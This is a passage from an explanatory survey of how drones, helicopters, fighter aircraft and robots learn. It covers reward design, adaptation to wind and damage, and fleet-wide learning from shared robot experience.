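Swift's engineers had used motion capture to prepare it on the course it would race. The organisers of a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 supplied drones with a single camera and banned external tracking, such as motion capture, and precise measurement of the course. Live Science reported that the Delft drone flew without a preloaded map, but Bahnam and colleagues describe how it compared its camera images with a map of the gates.

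The Delft drone won the time trial, then raced three human world champions in a knockout tournament. It completed its first two heats, each two laps of 11 gates, in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, and neither opponent finished. Bahnam and colleagues report that it also won the final, although the results list no finishing time for either drone. The drone therefore never beat a human who completed the course in the same heat, but there is little doubt that it was faster, because the fastest human time in the tournament was 19.14 seconds.

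Faster networks were also less reliable. The team's most dependable one, M23, took about 23 seconds and completed 88 per cent of its 43 flights. Hardware or development problems caused most of the failures. The team chose its fastest network, M16, for the later rounds against humans. Putting speed ahead of reliability may have been right for a race, but it would not suit an airline.

### Inferring what the pilot intended

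The goal in helicopter aerobatics is harder to score than the goal in a drone race, so researchers at Stanford used demonstrations to work it out before letting the machine improve on its own flights. Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, used a pilot's flights to find a model of a radio-controlled helicopter and a reward. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, extended this to much harder manoeuvres.

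In the tic-toc, the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. The researchers repeatedly tried to write out the path by hand and failed each time. The project's expert pilot, Garett Oku (Live Science, *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly*), could fly such manoeuvres, but not perfectly. The team usually recorded about ten demonstrations of each manoeuvre and kept the best five or so.

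The researchers assumed that the pilot had one path in mind and that each of the five demonstrations was an imperfect copy of it, stretched or compressed in time. Their algorithm aligned the recordings with its current estimate of the path, used the aligned recordings and the helicopter's physics to improve the estimate, and repeated both steps. Averaging the recordings would not have worked, because the pilot flew at a slightly different pace each time. Two seconds into the manoeuvre, the helicopter might be upside down in one recording and still turning over in another. The average could also be a path that no helicopter can fly. The researchers could also add the kind of advice an instructor might give, such as that a good flip stays in one place.

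The aligned recordings also improved the model of the helicopter. The original model, based on 20 minutes of flying, was sometimes wrong by as much as 3g in vertical acceleration during aerobatics. The researchers then used optimal control, which calculates the best commands from a model, with a reward that penalised departures from the intended path. The helicopter did learn from its own flights, though not by trial and error as Swift did. After each flight, the team could use the new data to correct the model and recalculate the controller. For one airshow, this reduced the typical position error (the root mean square) from 3.29 metres to 1.75.

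The helicopter flew the tic-toc on its first attempt with the new method, and its expert pilot agreed that it flew better than he had in his demonstrations. It also landed 25 times with the engine off, without damage. These landings end in a flare. The researchers took the target path for the flare from the pilot's best demonstration and slowed it down so that the helicopter would stop moving forward before touchdown. Nobody had to explain how to judge a flare, although the helicopter had precise measurements of its height and speed that a pilot would not have.

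### Air combat

A dogfight adds an opponent who reacts. In August 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, staged simulated dogfights in which a policy trained by Heron Systems, a small American company, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The policy received the other aircraft's exact position, which a pilot would have to judge by eye.

DARPA and the US Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate how other aeroplanes handle. Learned controllers first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 it manoeuvred against a crewed F-16 at close range, with safety pilots on board. DARPA said in 2024 that its teams had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, but did not say which side had won.

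In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew Centaur, software from the German company Helsing, on a Gripen E fighter. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft in long-range engagements and signalled to the pilot when to fire, and on the third flight the opponent was another real Gripen. The flights show that a learned controller can handle a fighter in the air, but they are much weaker evidence of how well it fights, because the announcements included neither scores nor the rewards used in training.

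### Practice for robot hands

Cloth, cardboard and liquids are hard to simulate accurately, so Physical Intelligence had its robots practise on real ones. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called RECAP. A robot that already performs a task moderately well attempts it many times. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake, as in HG-DAgger.

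The reward is −1 for every time step, with a large penalty if the attempt fails. The critic therefore learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Suppose it predicts 100 steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 30 more. The advantage over that stretch is −50 − 30 + 100 = 20, because the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot had fumbled and the critic had predicted 80 more steps instead, the advantage would be −30.

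RECAP keeps the fumbles in its training data. It labels each action "positive" or "negative", depending on whether the action's advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and trains the policy to reproduce each action given its label. In use, the robot always receives the "positive" label, so it produces the kind of action that went better than expected. An older method, advantage-weighted regression, gives actions with a high advantage more weight in training and so makes little use of the rest. When Amin and colleagues compared the two methods using the same data, RECAP folded far more T-shirts and shorts per hour.

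RECAP produced the gains on the hardest tasks described in the previous section. In a separate test of practice without human corrections, robots folded about 50 per cent more T-shirts and shorts per hour after two rounds of 300 attempts each. Practice can make a robot slightly faster because the critic can reward every step saved. People can fix large mistakes by taking over a moving robot, but they cannot easily teach it small gains in speed this way. Box assembly needed more data. Throughput fell after the first round, which included 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human help, but had doubled by the end of the second.

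The robots still depended on people to reset the scene and judge the results. They also explored little, mostly trying small random variations on what they already did, so RECAP is better at refining a skill than at discovering a new one.

Practice on one task can make a robot worse at others. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, tested whether practising many tasks together avoids this. They started with Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model, which succeeded about 30 per cent of the time at picking up household objects in a simulator. They then had it practise sets of 1 to 144 tasks, each combining an object with a room, in ten rounds of 20 attempts per task. The largest set required 28,800 attempts.

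They compared three ways of using the results:

- Filtered fine-tuning trains the policy to imitate its own successful attempts.
- Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged. The policy proposes 32 possible actions, and the robot carries out the one that a trained critic rates highest.
- OGPO, short for "off-policy generative policy optimization", changes the policy so that it produces actions the critic rates highly.

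When the robot practised several tasks, OGPO's success rate on those tasks was 43 to 50 percentage points higher than filtered fine-tuning's, and best-of-N's was 15 to 21 points higher. With enough variety in training, the methods with a critic also improved on tasks the robot had never practised. They beat the original model by up to 58 points in new rooms and by up to 39 points with new objects. But after practice on a single task, performance on new objects got worse.

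Filtered fine-tuning learns from practice only by copying whole attempts that succeeded. It therefore copies any clumsy moves in a successful attempt and discards any good moves made before the mistake in a failed one. A critic can distinguish good moves from clumsy ones, and Korniak and colleagues found that it carried over to similar objects. For example, training on spatulas seemed to help with forks and knives, which need a similar grasp.

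Changing the policy could also make performance worse. With wine bottles, which were unlike most of the training objects, OGPO succeeded only 12 per cent of the time even after practice on 144 tasks. That was well below the original model's success rate, while best-of-N reached 44 per cent. On a second set of tasks, which differed more from one another, practice did not carry over to new tasks at all. The experiments were entirely in simulation, so they do not show whether real robots would gain as much.

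### What the reward leaves out

Swift's reward did not take its opponent into account, so Swift could earn a high reward and still lose a race it was leading. Human pilots with a clear lead could slow down to avoid crashing, but Swift always flew for the fastest expected time. Of its ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and in the other two it was slower. Suppose a drone with a safe lead would finish 85 per cent of the time at full speed and 97 per cent of the time at a slower pace that still wins. A pilot would slow down, but a policy trained to make fast progress may not, because the reward for extra speed can outweigh the expected penalty for crashing.

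Swift also had no information about where its opponent was, so a better reward alone would not have been enough. The Delft drone lacked this information too. In a race between four autonomous drones, it caught up with slower ones, flew into one of them and finished third.

The usual first response is to add a term to the reward. Bahnam and colleagues penalised their drone for pointing its camera away from the gates, because the simulator gave it an accurate position whether or not the gates were in view. Without the penalty, it might have learned manoeuvres that left the real drone unable to estimate its position. But every new term needs a weight, and too much weight on keeping the gates in view could make the drone take a slower path.

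Demonstrations can supply some of what engineers find hard to write down. Once the Stanford researchers had inferred the pilot's intended path from demonstrations, a wide range of rewards worked well, which was often not the case when they wrote the path by hand. Engineers can also keep the policy close to behaviour already in the data, as RECAP does, so that it is less able to exploit a flaw in the reward. But this also prevents the policy from finding a radically different way to fly.

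People can also judge the results directly. Amin and colleagues set up a T-shirt so that their robot often folded it with the collar facing down. They counted these folds as failures, and after two rounds of 600 attempts the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time. This required no new demonstrations, but someone first had to notice which way the collar faced and decide that it mattered.

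## What does a single machine have to learn for itself?

A single machine has to learn the current state of its own body and surroundings, such as how heavy its load is, how hard the wind is blowing or which joint has failed. It rarely has to learn the whole skill. In the experiments below, engineers gave each machine most of its skill beforehand and left it to make a small correction in use, which took from half a second to a few hours.

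### Why identical machines differ

No two aircraft of the same type behave exactly alike. One might have a slightly misaligned airspeed sensor. Another might have a worn actuator that moves the rudder a little late, or might carry most of its cargo near the tail. They also fly from different airports in different weather. A home robot also has to suit its users, who may want their shirts folded in a particular way.

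Engineers can train one policy on the whole range of conditions, as they do in domain randomisation, but they can't specify in advance where in that range a given machine will be on a given day. Ground staff can reduce that uncertainty by weighing the cargo and recalibrating sensors, and once one robot has mapped a building, its operator can send the map to the others. The machine still has to learn for itself about changes that happen during the job or that nobody notices, such as a gust, gradual wear or a failed joint, and about the preferences of users who are new to the fleet.

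A machine has to identify which fault it has, not just detect that something is wrong. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026), which reports tests on a 68 kg four-legged robot, describes two common joint faults. A joint may lock, for instance when a gear breaks, or its motor may lose power so that the joint swings freely. The two faults call for different gaits because a robot may be able to lean on a stiff leg like a crutch, but a limp one will fold under it.

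### Inferring conditions from recent movement

If a robot commands its knee to straighten and the knee moves less than usual, the robot may be carrying extra weight. Rapid motor adaptation (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, *RMA*, 2021) uses such differences between commanded and actual movement to infer conditions the robot cannot measure.

The researchers first used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a walking policy with access to 17 facts about the robot and ground, including the load, the strength of each motor and the friction. An encoder compressed these facts into eight numbers. A real robot has no access to the 17 facts, so the researchers trained another network, the adaptation module, to estimate the eight numbers from the last half-second of movements and commands. They gathered its training data while the simulated robot walked using the module's imperfect estimates, for the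 same reason that DAgger collects examples from a machine's own mistakes.

On the real robot, the policy chose joint positions 100 times a second and the module updated its estimate 10 times a second. The weights of both networks stayed fixed. The 12 kg robot could carry another 12 kg, although the training loads were at most 6 kg. It also crossed an oily plastic sheet, with plastic wrapped round its feet, in 90 per cent of runs. In one analysed run, the estimate changed when the feet slipped and stayed changed after the gait had recovered, which was correct because the floor was still slippery.

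The indoor tests usually had only five trials each, so the simulations give a better comparison. In simulation, the robot succeeded 73.5 per cent of the time with the module and 52.1 per cent with the same policy but no module. With the true values instead of the module's estimates, it succeeded 76.2 per cent of the time, so the module recovered nearly all the benefit of knowing them. A policy trained to cope with every condition without estimating any of them succeeded 62.4 per cent of the time, because a gait that has to suit both ice and concrete must be cautious.

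A version that estimated the physical quantities themselves did worse, at 56.5 per cent. A heavy load and a weak motor can have the same effect on a leg, and the robot needs only the right response, whatever the cause. Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) had more success with physical estimates in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, probably because they varied only the range of the joints and the weight of the body, which are easier to tell apart. They chose physical estimates for their real robot because engineers can read them.

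Their module identified a change in about 0.4 seconds. With the front right leg restricted to 30 per cent of its normal range, the robot succeeded in eight of ten trials, compared with two of ten without adaptation. With the leg restricted to 10 per cent, it succeeded in only three of ten. With a 5 kg load, it succeeded in five of ten, compared with none without adaptation. The researchers used software to restrict an otherwise working leg, and a broken leg might behave less predictably.

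### Refitting a few numbers in flight

A drone in wind has a similar problem, but the force on it changes with its own speed and attitude as well as with the weather. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, split the unexplained force into two parts:

force ≈ φ(state) × a

Here φ is a neural network that turns the drone's present motion into a set of basic force patterns that are the same in every wind. The 12 numbers in a measure how much of each pattern the current wind produces. The researchers trained φ on 12 minutes of flight, two minutes in each of six steady winds up to 22 km/h, and then left it unchanged. In flight, the drone adjusts only its estimate of a, written â.

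In simplified form, the control law is

command = force needed for the planned path − K × tracking error − φ(state) × â

The middle term is ordinary feedback, and the last term cancels the wind. At each step the controller also changes the estimate:

change in â = −λâ + G₁ × (measured force − predicted force) + G₂ × tracking error

K, λ, G₁ and G₂ set the strength of each correction. In the simplest case, there is one force pattern and φ equals 1. If the wind pushes the drone to the right with 3 newtons of force but the estimate â is 2, the measured force exceeds the prediction, so â rises. If the drone has also drifted right of its path, the tracking error raises â further. The command then includes a stronger push to the left. The first term steadily pulls â back towards zero, which helps keep the estimate stable when the drone's movements provide little information about the wind.

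The controller made this adjustment 50 times a second on a computer the size of a credit card. The drone flew a figure of eight in a wind tunnel, and the researchers measured its average distance from the planned path:

| Controller | Calm | 15.1 km/h | 30.6 km/h | 43.6 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback that corrects slowly for wind | 10.8 cm | 9.9 cm | 14.7 cm | 21.6 cm |
| INDI, an established adaptive method | 6.3 cm | 5.9 cm | 8.2 cm | 10.1 cm |
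| Neural-Fly, with φ from another drone | 3.4 cm | 4.4 cm | 5.9 cm | 9.4 cm |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 cm | 3.7 cm | 5.3 cm | 8.7 cm |

The two strongest winds were outside the training range. For the third row, the researchers trained φ on a different drone that weighed 1.4 kg instead of 2.6 kg, and the error grew by less than a centimetre. Most of what φ had learned therefore applied to both aircraft, and the drone had to learn only 12 numbers on each flight. But both drones had four rotors, so this does not show that φ would transfer to an aeroplane.

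O'Connell and colleagues also proved that the tracking error shrinks exponentially to a residual error, which is larger if φ is inaccurate, the sensors are noisy or the wind changes quickly. They chose not to adapt the whole network in flight because doing so is too slow for the control loop and could produce unpredictable commands that make the drone unstable.

### Searching for a way to move after damage

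A robot that has lost a leg may need an entirely different gait. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) gave a six-legged robot a large repertoire of gaits in advance, so that it could search for one that still worked.

The researchers described each gait by the share of time each of the robot's six legs spent on the ground, rounded to one of five values. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible types. A computer searched for the fastest gait of each type in simulation by varying 36 settings that controlled the joints. After 40 million simulated trials, which took about two weeks, the repertoire held about 13,000 gaits and their speeds.

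When the robot's performance drops, it tries the gait with the highest predicted speed and measures the result with a camera. It then revises its predictions:

predicted speed = speed in simulation + correction from tests of similar gaits

Suppose a gait that relies on the missing leg is predicted to reach 0.30 metres per second but reaches only 0.05. The robot lowers its prediction for that gait by 0.25, for very similar gaits by nearly as much, and for very different ones hardly at all. One failure can therefore rule out hundreds of gaits. In choosing each later test, the robot considers both predicted speed and uncertainty, so it sometimes tries a type of gait it knows little about. It stops when a gait it has tested is faster than 90 per cent of the best speed still predicted for any gait.

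The researchers tested the robot with one leg shortened, unpowered or missing, and with two legs missing. Across the four conditions, it took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials to find a good gait. The new gaits reached 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, while a standard hand-designed gait had slowed to 0.05 or less. A robot arm with broken or misaligned joints usually recovered in under 30 seconds. The robots didn't need to diagnose the damage, but they had to survive the unsuccessful trials, and an aircraft with a damaged wing may not survive even one.

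The method also relies on the simulated repertoire still containing something useful. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) points out that methods that adjust the controls directly often assume the damaged robot still resembles the simulated one. The robot can instead build a new model of its body, which can handle larger changes but needs more data.

More recent walking policies avoid an explicit search. In *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025), researchers trained separate policies for a robot missing different numbers of limbs, then trained a single network to reproduce all their actions. They tested the network on a real robot with three patterns of damage that were not in its training. On the undamaged robot, the network did not travel a statistically significantly shorter distance than the original policy.

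In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robot bodies and gave it a much longer memory than earlier walking policies. A six-layer version can use up to about 18 seconds of past movement. When the researchers locked a four-legged robot's knee, it tipped forwards, then shifted its weight back and walked on three legs after two or three seconds. They also cut off its lower legs, and the robot stepped on the spot until it learned to swing its thighs widely. This took seven or eight seconds according to the paper's text, but tens of seconds according to a caption.

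The memory can also carry over after a fall to the next attempt. On two legs with no ankle motors, a robot fell on its first try but walked steadily on its third. Liu and colleagues presented the physical tests mostly as demonstrations, so they show what the policy can do but not how often it fails. In Li and colleagues' simulations, a policy of this kind did worse than one that estimated the joint ranges and weight separately. But they had trained their estimator on the same two kinds of change they tested, and it could not represent stilts or a missing limb.

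### Practising on one robot

All of these machines can react within seconds or minutes because they only have to work out which known response to use. A robot that keeps failing to push a plug into a socket, however, may need to learn a new movement. In *RL Token* (2026), Xu, Springenberg and colleagues at Physical Intelligence describe a method for this called RLT. It leaves the company's large π0.6 model unchanged and trains a small policy to correct its actions.

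People first demonstrate the task for one to ten hours, and engineers use the recordings to fine-tune the large model. They also train a small network to compress the model's internal account of the scene into a short list of numbers, the "RL token". Then they freeze both. As the robot practises, the large model proposes a chunk of movements, and the small policy, called the actor, receives the proposal and the token and produces its own version of the first fifth of a second. As in RECAP, a person marks each attempt as a success or failure, and a critic learns from the marks. Training adjusts the actor to maximise

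critic's estimate of success − β × (distance from the large model's proposal)²

The second term keeps the actor close to movements that already make sense. Removing it caused the largest drop in performance of any change the researchers tested. But an actor that always sees the proposal may copy it, so they hid the proposal in a random share of the training examples.

The robot practised the hardest part of each of four tasks 400 to 1,000 times, which produced between 15 minutes and five hours of data. Its success rate at driving a small screw rose from 20 to 65 per cent. It did the hardest part of plugging in a charger and an Ethernet cable about three times as fast as before. On the Ethernet task, half of its attempts were faster than every human demonstration. The robot had learned to press the plug against the socket and wiggle it, which nobody had shown it.

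*eRLT* (2026), a follow-up, also freezes the large model and trains small networks around it. Its experiments indicate that the robot can perform better when the small networks receive only some of the large model's internal signals, but the best selection depends on the task. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that improve after deployment, describes similar small corrections for humanoids, including one method that learns only the adjustment needed for a new motion.

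RLT shows that a robot can improve on its own data, but not that every robot must do so. Wiggling the plug would probably help any similar robot with the same kind of socket. Other parts of the correction may compensate for one arm's slack or one camera's position, and would be useless or harmful on other robots. An engineer would have to copy the trained actor to several other robots and measure how much worse it performed to separate the general parts from the machine-specific ones.

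### Updating an estimate or rewriting the skill

A machine can adapt by updating an estimate of its conditions or by changing the skill itself. Suppose an aircraft corrects drift by a control movement equal to k times the drift. In calm air k should be 1.0, and in gusts of 20 knots it should be 1.6. One design estimates the gusts and calculates

k = 1.0 + 0.03 × gust speed in knots

When the air calms, k returns to 1.0. Another design retrains k on recent landings. After a gusty winter, k is 1.6, and the machine overcorrects on the first calm day of spring because it no longer stores the old value.

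Rapid motor adaptation, Neural-Fly and LocoFormer work like the first design. When Liu and colleagues locked the wheels of a robot that normally rolls, it started walking, and when they unlocked them it went back to rolling. Cully's robot updates its predictions about a fixed repertoire. RLT changes weights, as in the second design, but only in the small networks.

An estimate is also easier to check in advance, because engineers can run a fixed policy through the whole range of gust speeds or loads but can't test weights that training has yet to produce. However, the machine can only combine responses it already has. Neural-Fly worked in winds stronger than those in its training data, but its 12 numbers cannot describe a force pattern that is missing from φ. Heavy ice on a rotor might create such a pattern, and then someone would have to retrain the network.

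### What can go wrong when a machine learns alone

One machine gathers data slowly, especially about the moments that matter most. At four landings a day and six seconds per flare, an aircraft records less than two and a half hours of flaring a year. Even a little practice can harm a machine that is still clumsy. Kumar and colleagues thought collecting three to five minutes of walking data on rocky ground might be impractical, because the robot would keep falling and damage itself.

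Slow learning can be worse than none. In the simulations of rapid motor adaptation, an alternative method needed 40,000 steps of experience to tune the eight numbers, but conditions changed about every 100 steps, so the tuning was always out of date. The robot succeeded 41.7 per cent of the time with this method, compared with 52.1 per cent when it did not adapt.

Rare events are harder to learn. If one landing in 10,000 involves a dangerous change of wind close to the ground, an aircraft that lands four times a day has an 86 per cent chance of not meeting one in a year, and a 23 per cent chance of not meeting one in ten years. Until it meets one, its own experience would suggest that such winds do not occur, so the examples have to come from simulation or other aircraft.

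A machine can also learn accidental features of the place where it works. O'Connell and colleagues had to guard against this even with six winds. Their drone tilted into the wind, so each wind came with a typical tilt, and the network φ could have memorised which forces went with which tilt instead of learning how air pushes on the drone. They trained a second network to predict the wind from φ's output, and penalised φ when the prediction was accurate. An aircraft that always uses one runway may learn similar coincidences, such as turbulence that always comes from the same row of trees, and its performance there would not reveal the error.

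Finally, a network that learns something new may lose what it knew before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989. They taught a small network to add 1 to other numbers and then to add 2, and as it learned the second set of sums it lost the first. This happens because training on the new task changes weights that the old task also depends on. An aircraft that retrains itself on thousands of ordinary landings could therefore lose its response to dangerous winds, and nobody would find out until it flew into one.

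Engineers can mix old examples into the new training data, if the machine has room to store them. They can also make important weights harder to change. Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, trained networks to minimise

error on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, and Fᵢ measures how much the old task depends on it. This slows forgetting but leaves less room for new skills. Freezing the large model, as RLT does, protects the old skill completely, but the robot then has to know when to use the correction. During practice a person made that decision, and Xu and colleagues could afterwards train the large model to make the switch itself. If it switches at the wrong moment, the robot can still fail at a task that it has not forgotten.

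## How do fleets of machines learn from shared experience, and how much do they gain?

A fleet learns by sending the experience of all its machines to one place, training one policy on it and copying that policy back to every machine. In an October 2026 experiment, 96 robots practised packing phones into boxes for a working day. Their shared policy failed about one attempt in five beforehand and about one in sixty afterwards. Larger fleets generally did better than smaller ones, but they also collected more data, so their size doesn't fully explain the difference.

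### Copying a skill nobody can describe

Engineers can copy a trained policy exactly to a thousand machines in minutes, whereas every student pilot has to learn the landing flare from scratch. Like an apprenticeship, copying passes on a skill without putting it into words. It works only if the receiving machine has a similar body and similar sensors, because the policy turns particular sensor readings into particular movements. Mounting the camera a few centimetres lower, for example, changes the images the policy receives.

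*Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well copies of a policy work on two robots that had supplied no training data. Both were two-armed G2s from the Chinese manufacturer AgiBot, the same model as the training robots. The best phone-packing policy succeeded in 59 of 60 trials on each. Six people who did the same job by operating the robots remotely varied much more, succeeding in anywhere from 5 to 19 of 20 trials. They would surely have done better with their own hands, but their results show how unevenly people pick up a new skill.

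Other policies performed less consistently from robot to robot. One that plugged in a phone charger succeeded in 43 of 60 trials on one test robot and 28 of 60 on the other. This was the largest gap among more than 50 policies, so luck may explain part of it. But during training, too, some of the 96 robots succeeded in most of their attempts while others running much the same policy failed in most of theirs. Robots running exact copies of a policy can differ in skill, for the reasons given in the previous section.

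### What machines can share

Machines can share raw experience, meaning recordings of what they sensed, what they did and how it turned out. Engineers can use these recordings to train any later model, but the files are large. A recording of one two- or three-minute attempt at packing a phone takes up about 1.6 gigabytes.

Machines can also share parameters. In federated averaging, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, each machine trains its own copy of a network and sends back only the weights. The operator then combines them:

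shared weights = Σ (nₖ/n) × weights of machine k

where nₖ is the number of examples machine k trained on and n is the total. The recordings never leave the machine, which saves bandwidth and protects privacy. But the copies have to start from the same weights and stay fairly close to them, because the average of two networks that do the job in different ways may not do it at all.

Written notes, such as a map or a list of gusty runways, are the most compact option. People can read and correct them, and a model that accepts instructions in language may be able to use them. They suit what Collins called relational knowledge, but they are little help with the movements of a landing flare.

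The robot fleets described below send raw experience to a central computer and receive parameters in return.

### Google's robot arms

In an early large example of fleet learning at Google, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) used 6 to 14 robot arms at a time to collect more than 800,000 attempts to pick up objects over two months, as reported in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*. A single arm would have needed at least a year, and possibly more than two.

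The arms had no demonstrations to copy. In each attempt, an arm moved its gripper in several steps, closed it and checked whether it had caught anything. Each step became a training example consisting of the camera image, the movement from that position to where the gripper finally closed, and whether the attempt succeeded. A network learned from these examples to predict the chance that a proposed movement would end in a successful grasp.

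To pick something up, the robot generated 64 possible movements, found the six with the best predictions, and generated 64 more that resembled those six. After three rounds it started the best movement it had found. It repeated the search two to five times a second, so it could adjust its movement if an object rolled away.

The arms were supposed to be identical, but their cameras sat at slightly different angles and their gripper fingers wore down unevenly. The engineers did not give the network the camera positions, so it had to estimate from the image how far the gripper was from the object. It repeated this estimate after every movement, which let it correct errors caused by a worn finger or a tilted camera. The differences between arms therefore became useful variety in the training data. Domain randomisation creates such variety in a simulator.

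Google's researchers later used reinforcement learning to train fleets of robots on many tasks, and to train mobile robots that sorted waste in office buildings. Those systems learned mostly from scratch, whereas the fleets of 2026 start with a vision-language-action model that can already do much of the job.

### Sending corrections round the fleet

In *SOP*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2026) connected ten AgiBot robots to one central computer. Four robots restocked grocery shelves, three folded laundry and three assembled boxes, all using one policy based on Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Each robot uploaded a recording of every attempt when it finished. The computer trained the policy continuously on these recordings and sent out new weights, which took seconds or tens of seconds to arrive. Each robot switched to the new weights between attempts.

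The computer gave every task an equal share of the training. Within each task, it mixed fresh recordings with stored demonstrations, and set the share of fresh ones by

fresh share = e^(α × fresh error) / (e^(α × fresh error) + e^(stored error))

The errors measure how badly the policy currently reproduces each kind of recording, and α is greater than 1, which gives the fresh recordings more weight. The researchers kept the share between 20 and 80 per cent. The stored demonstrations protect against forgetting, and the fresh recordings show where the current policy goes wrong.

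The policy trained with human corrections, collected by HG-DAgger, succeeded in 94 to 98 per cent of trials after three hours. A separate restocking test compared this method with collecting more demonstrations. Both started from a model trained on half of the usual data. Another 80 hours of demonstrations raised the success rate only from 57.6 to 61.2 per cent, because they mostly repeated what the policy could already do, whereas three hours of practice with corrections raised it from 57.1 to 80.0 per cent.

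### Learning While Deploying

In May 2026, a group that included several of the same researchers replaced imitation with reinforcement learning. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots doing eight tasks. Four were grocery restocking tasks. The other four were making tea, making fruit juice, making cocktails and packing shoes, and each took three to five minutes.

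An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. This reward is easy to define, but a robot that takes four minutes to make tea gets no feedback until it has made about 7,200 movements. A critic therefore learns Q(s, a), the expected reward if the robot takes action a in situation s. Each action is a chunk of 30 movements lasting one second. The reward is multiplied by γ = 0.9999 for every movement before it arrives, so faster successes are worth more, and a success four minutes away is worth about 0.49.

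Training moves each estimate towards this target:

target for Q(s, a) = reward during the chunk + γ³⁰ × quantile τ of V(s′)

Here s′ is the situation after the chunk, and V(s′) is the spread of values that the critic gives to actions recorded in situations like s′. Suppose there are ten recorded actions, eight valued at 0.2 and two at 0.9. Their average is 0.34, but their 85th percentile is 0.9. The 85th percentile is a better guide to what the robot could achieve from s′, because the robot need not repeat the eight low-value actions. Searching all possible actions for the highest value would be riskier, because the critic might overrate a movement that no robot has tried.

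The researchers also lowered τ when the values were widely spread:

τ = base level − 0.3 × spread

The spread runs from 0 to 1. The base level was 0.6 for training on stored data and 0.9 once the fleet was practising, subject to upper and lower limits. The critic was thus more cautious where the evidence was mixed, as fleet data often is, because different robots try different things in different conditions.

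The policy then shifts towards the actions the critic rates highly:

new probability of a ∝ original probability of a × e^(Q(s, a)/λ)

The original probability comes from a policy trained on demonstrations. The researchers set λ = 2, which multiplies the odds of choosing an action rated 0.9 over one rated 0.2 by about 1.4. Each shift is small, but the robot makes a new choice every second.

Applying this rule to a large model takes an extra technique, because the model produces a chunk of movements by starting from random noise and refining it in many small steps. Tracing the effect of every weight through all the steps is slow and unstable. Wang and colleagues used adjoint matching, which first finds the change to the finished movement that would most increase Q. It then carries that information back through the steps of the original policy and gives each one its own correction:

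new step = original step + (σ²/2λ) × slope of Q, carried back to that step

where σ depends on how far the refinement has got. The model can then learn each step separately.

Before the fleet started, the researchers trained the policy and critic on 652.5 hours of recordings. About half were demonstrations, and the rest were attempts by earlier policies and 188 hours of people deliberately exploring ways to fail. The fleet then practised for four hours, which added about 60 robot-hours of experience. People stepped in when a robot needed correcting.

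| Training | Average score, all eight tasks | Average score, four long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| RECAP | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Learning While Deploying, stored data only | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Learning While Deploying, with fleet practice | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The gain on long tasks was 23 points, of which 11 came from better use of stored recordings and 12 from the fleet's four hours. Robots also finished the long tasks about 24 seconds sooner on average than with demonstrations alone. Judges scored every stage of a long task, with half marks for a small flaw or a single retry, so the 0.91 is not a success rate. A robot that completed seven stages of an eight-stage task and failed the last would still score 0.875.

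The learning method mattered as much as the new data. When the researchers replaced the spread of values with a single number, the long-task score after fleet practice was 0.78, slightly below the full method's score without fleet practice. HG-DAgger used about as much new robot time as the full method and RECAP used about twice as much, but both scored lower than the full method. The study did not compare fleets of different sizes, so it doesn't show how much adding another robot to the fleet of 16 would have helped.

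### Using failures to choose which successes to copy

Yu and colleagues varied the size of the fleet, up to 96 robots, using an approach they call Collective Experience Learning. People first trained a separate policy for each of five tasks with demonstrations and corrections. After that, the robots learned only from their own actions, and people only marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene.

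A mark of "failure" doesn't tell the policy what it should have done. But another robot has probably got through the same difficulty, so the system looks for a recording of that. It takes up to three seconds of the failed attempt, stopping a third of a second before the end, because the last frames may show only the aftermath. It turns every frame into a list of numbers describing the camera images and the positions of the joints. Then it slides the failed clip along each successful recording to find the best match:

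cost of a match = average distance between paired frames

One robot may have moved faster than the other, so the search can advance one or two frames of the successful recording for each frame of the failed one. The system keeps the ten best matches and extends each by one second at both ends. If a robot drops the lid while closing the phone box, the search should find ten occasions when a robot put the lid on properly.

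The policy then practises those parts more often. Each chunk of a successful recording has a priority w, which changes after every search:

new w = 0.88 × old w + fraction of the chunk inside a matched clip

A chunk's chance of being used in training is proportional to its w, which starts at 0.5. If a new chunk falls entirely inside a match, its w rises to 0.88 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.44. If it falls outside every match, its w drops to 0.44, and it is used less than a third as often. If the same difficulty keeps returning, w approaches 1/(1 − 0.88), or about 8.3. The policy never imitates the failed actions.

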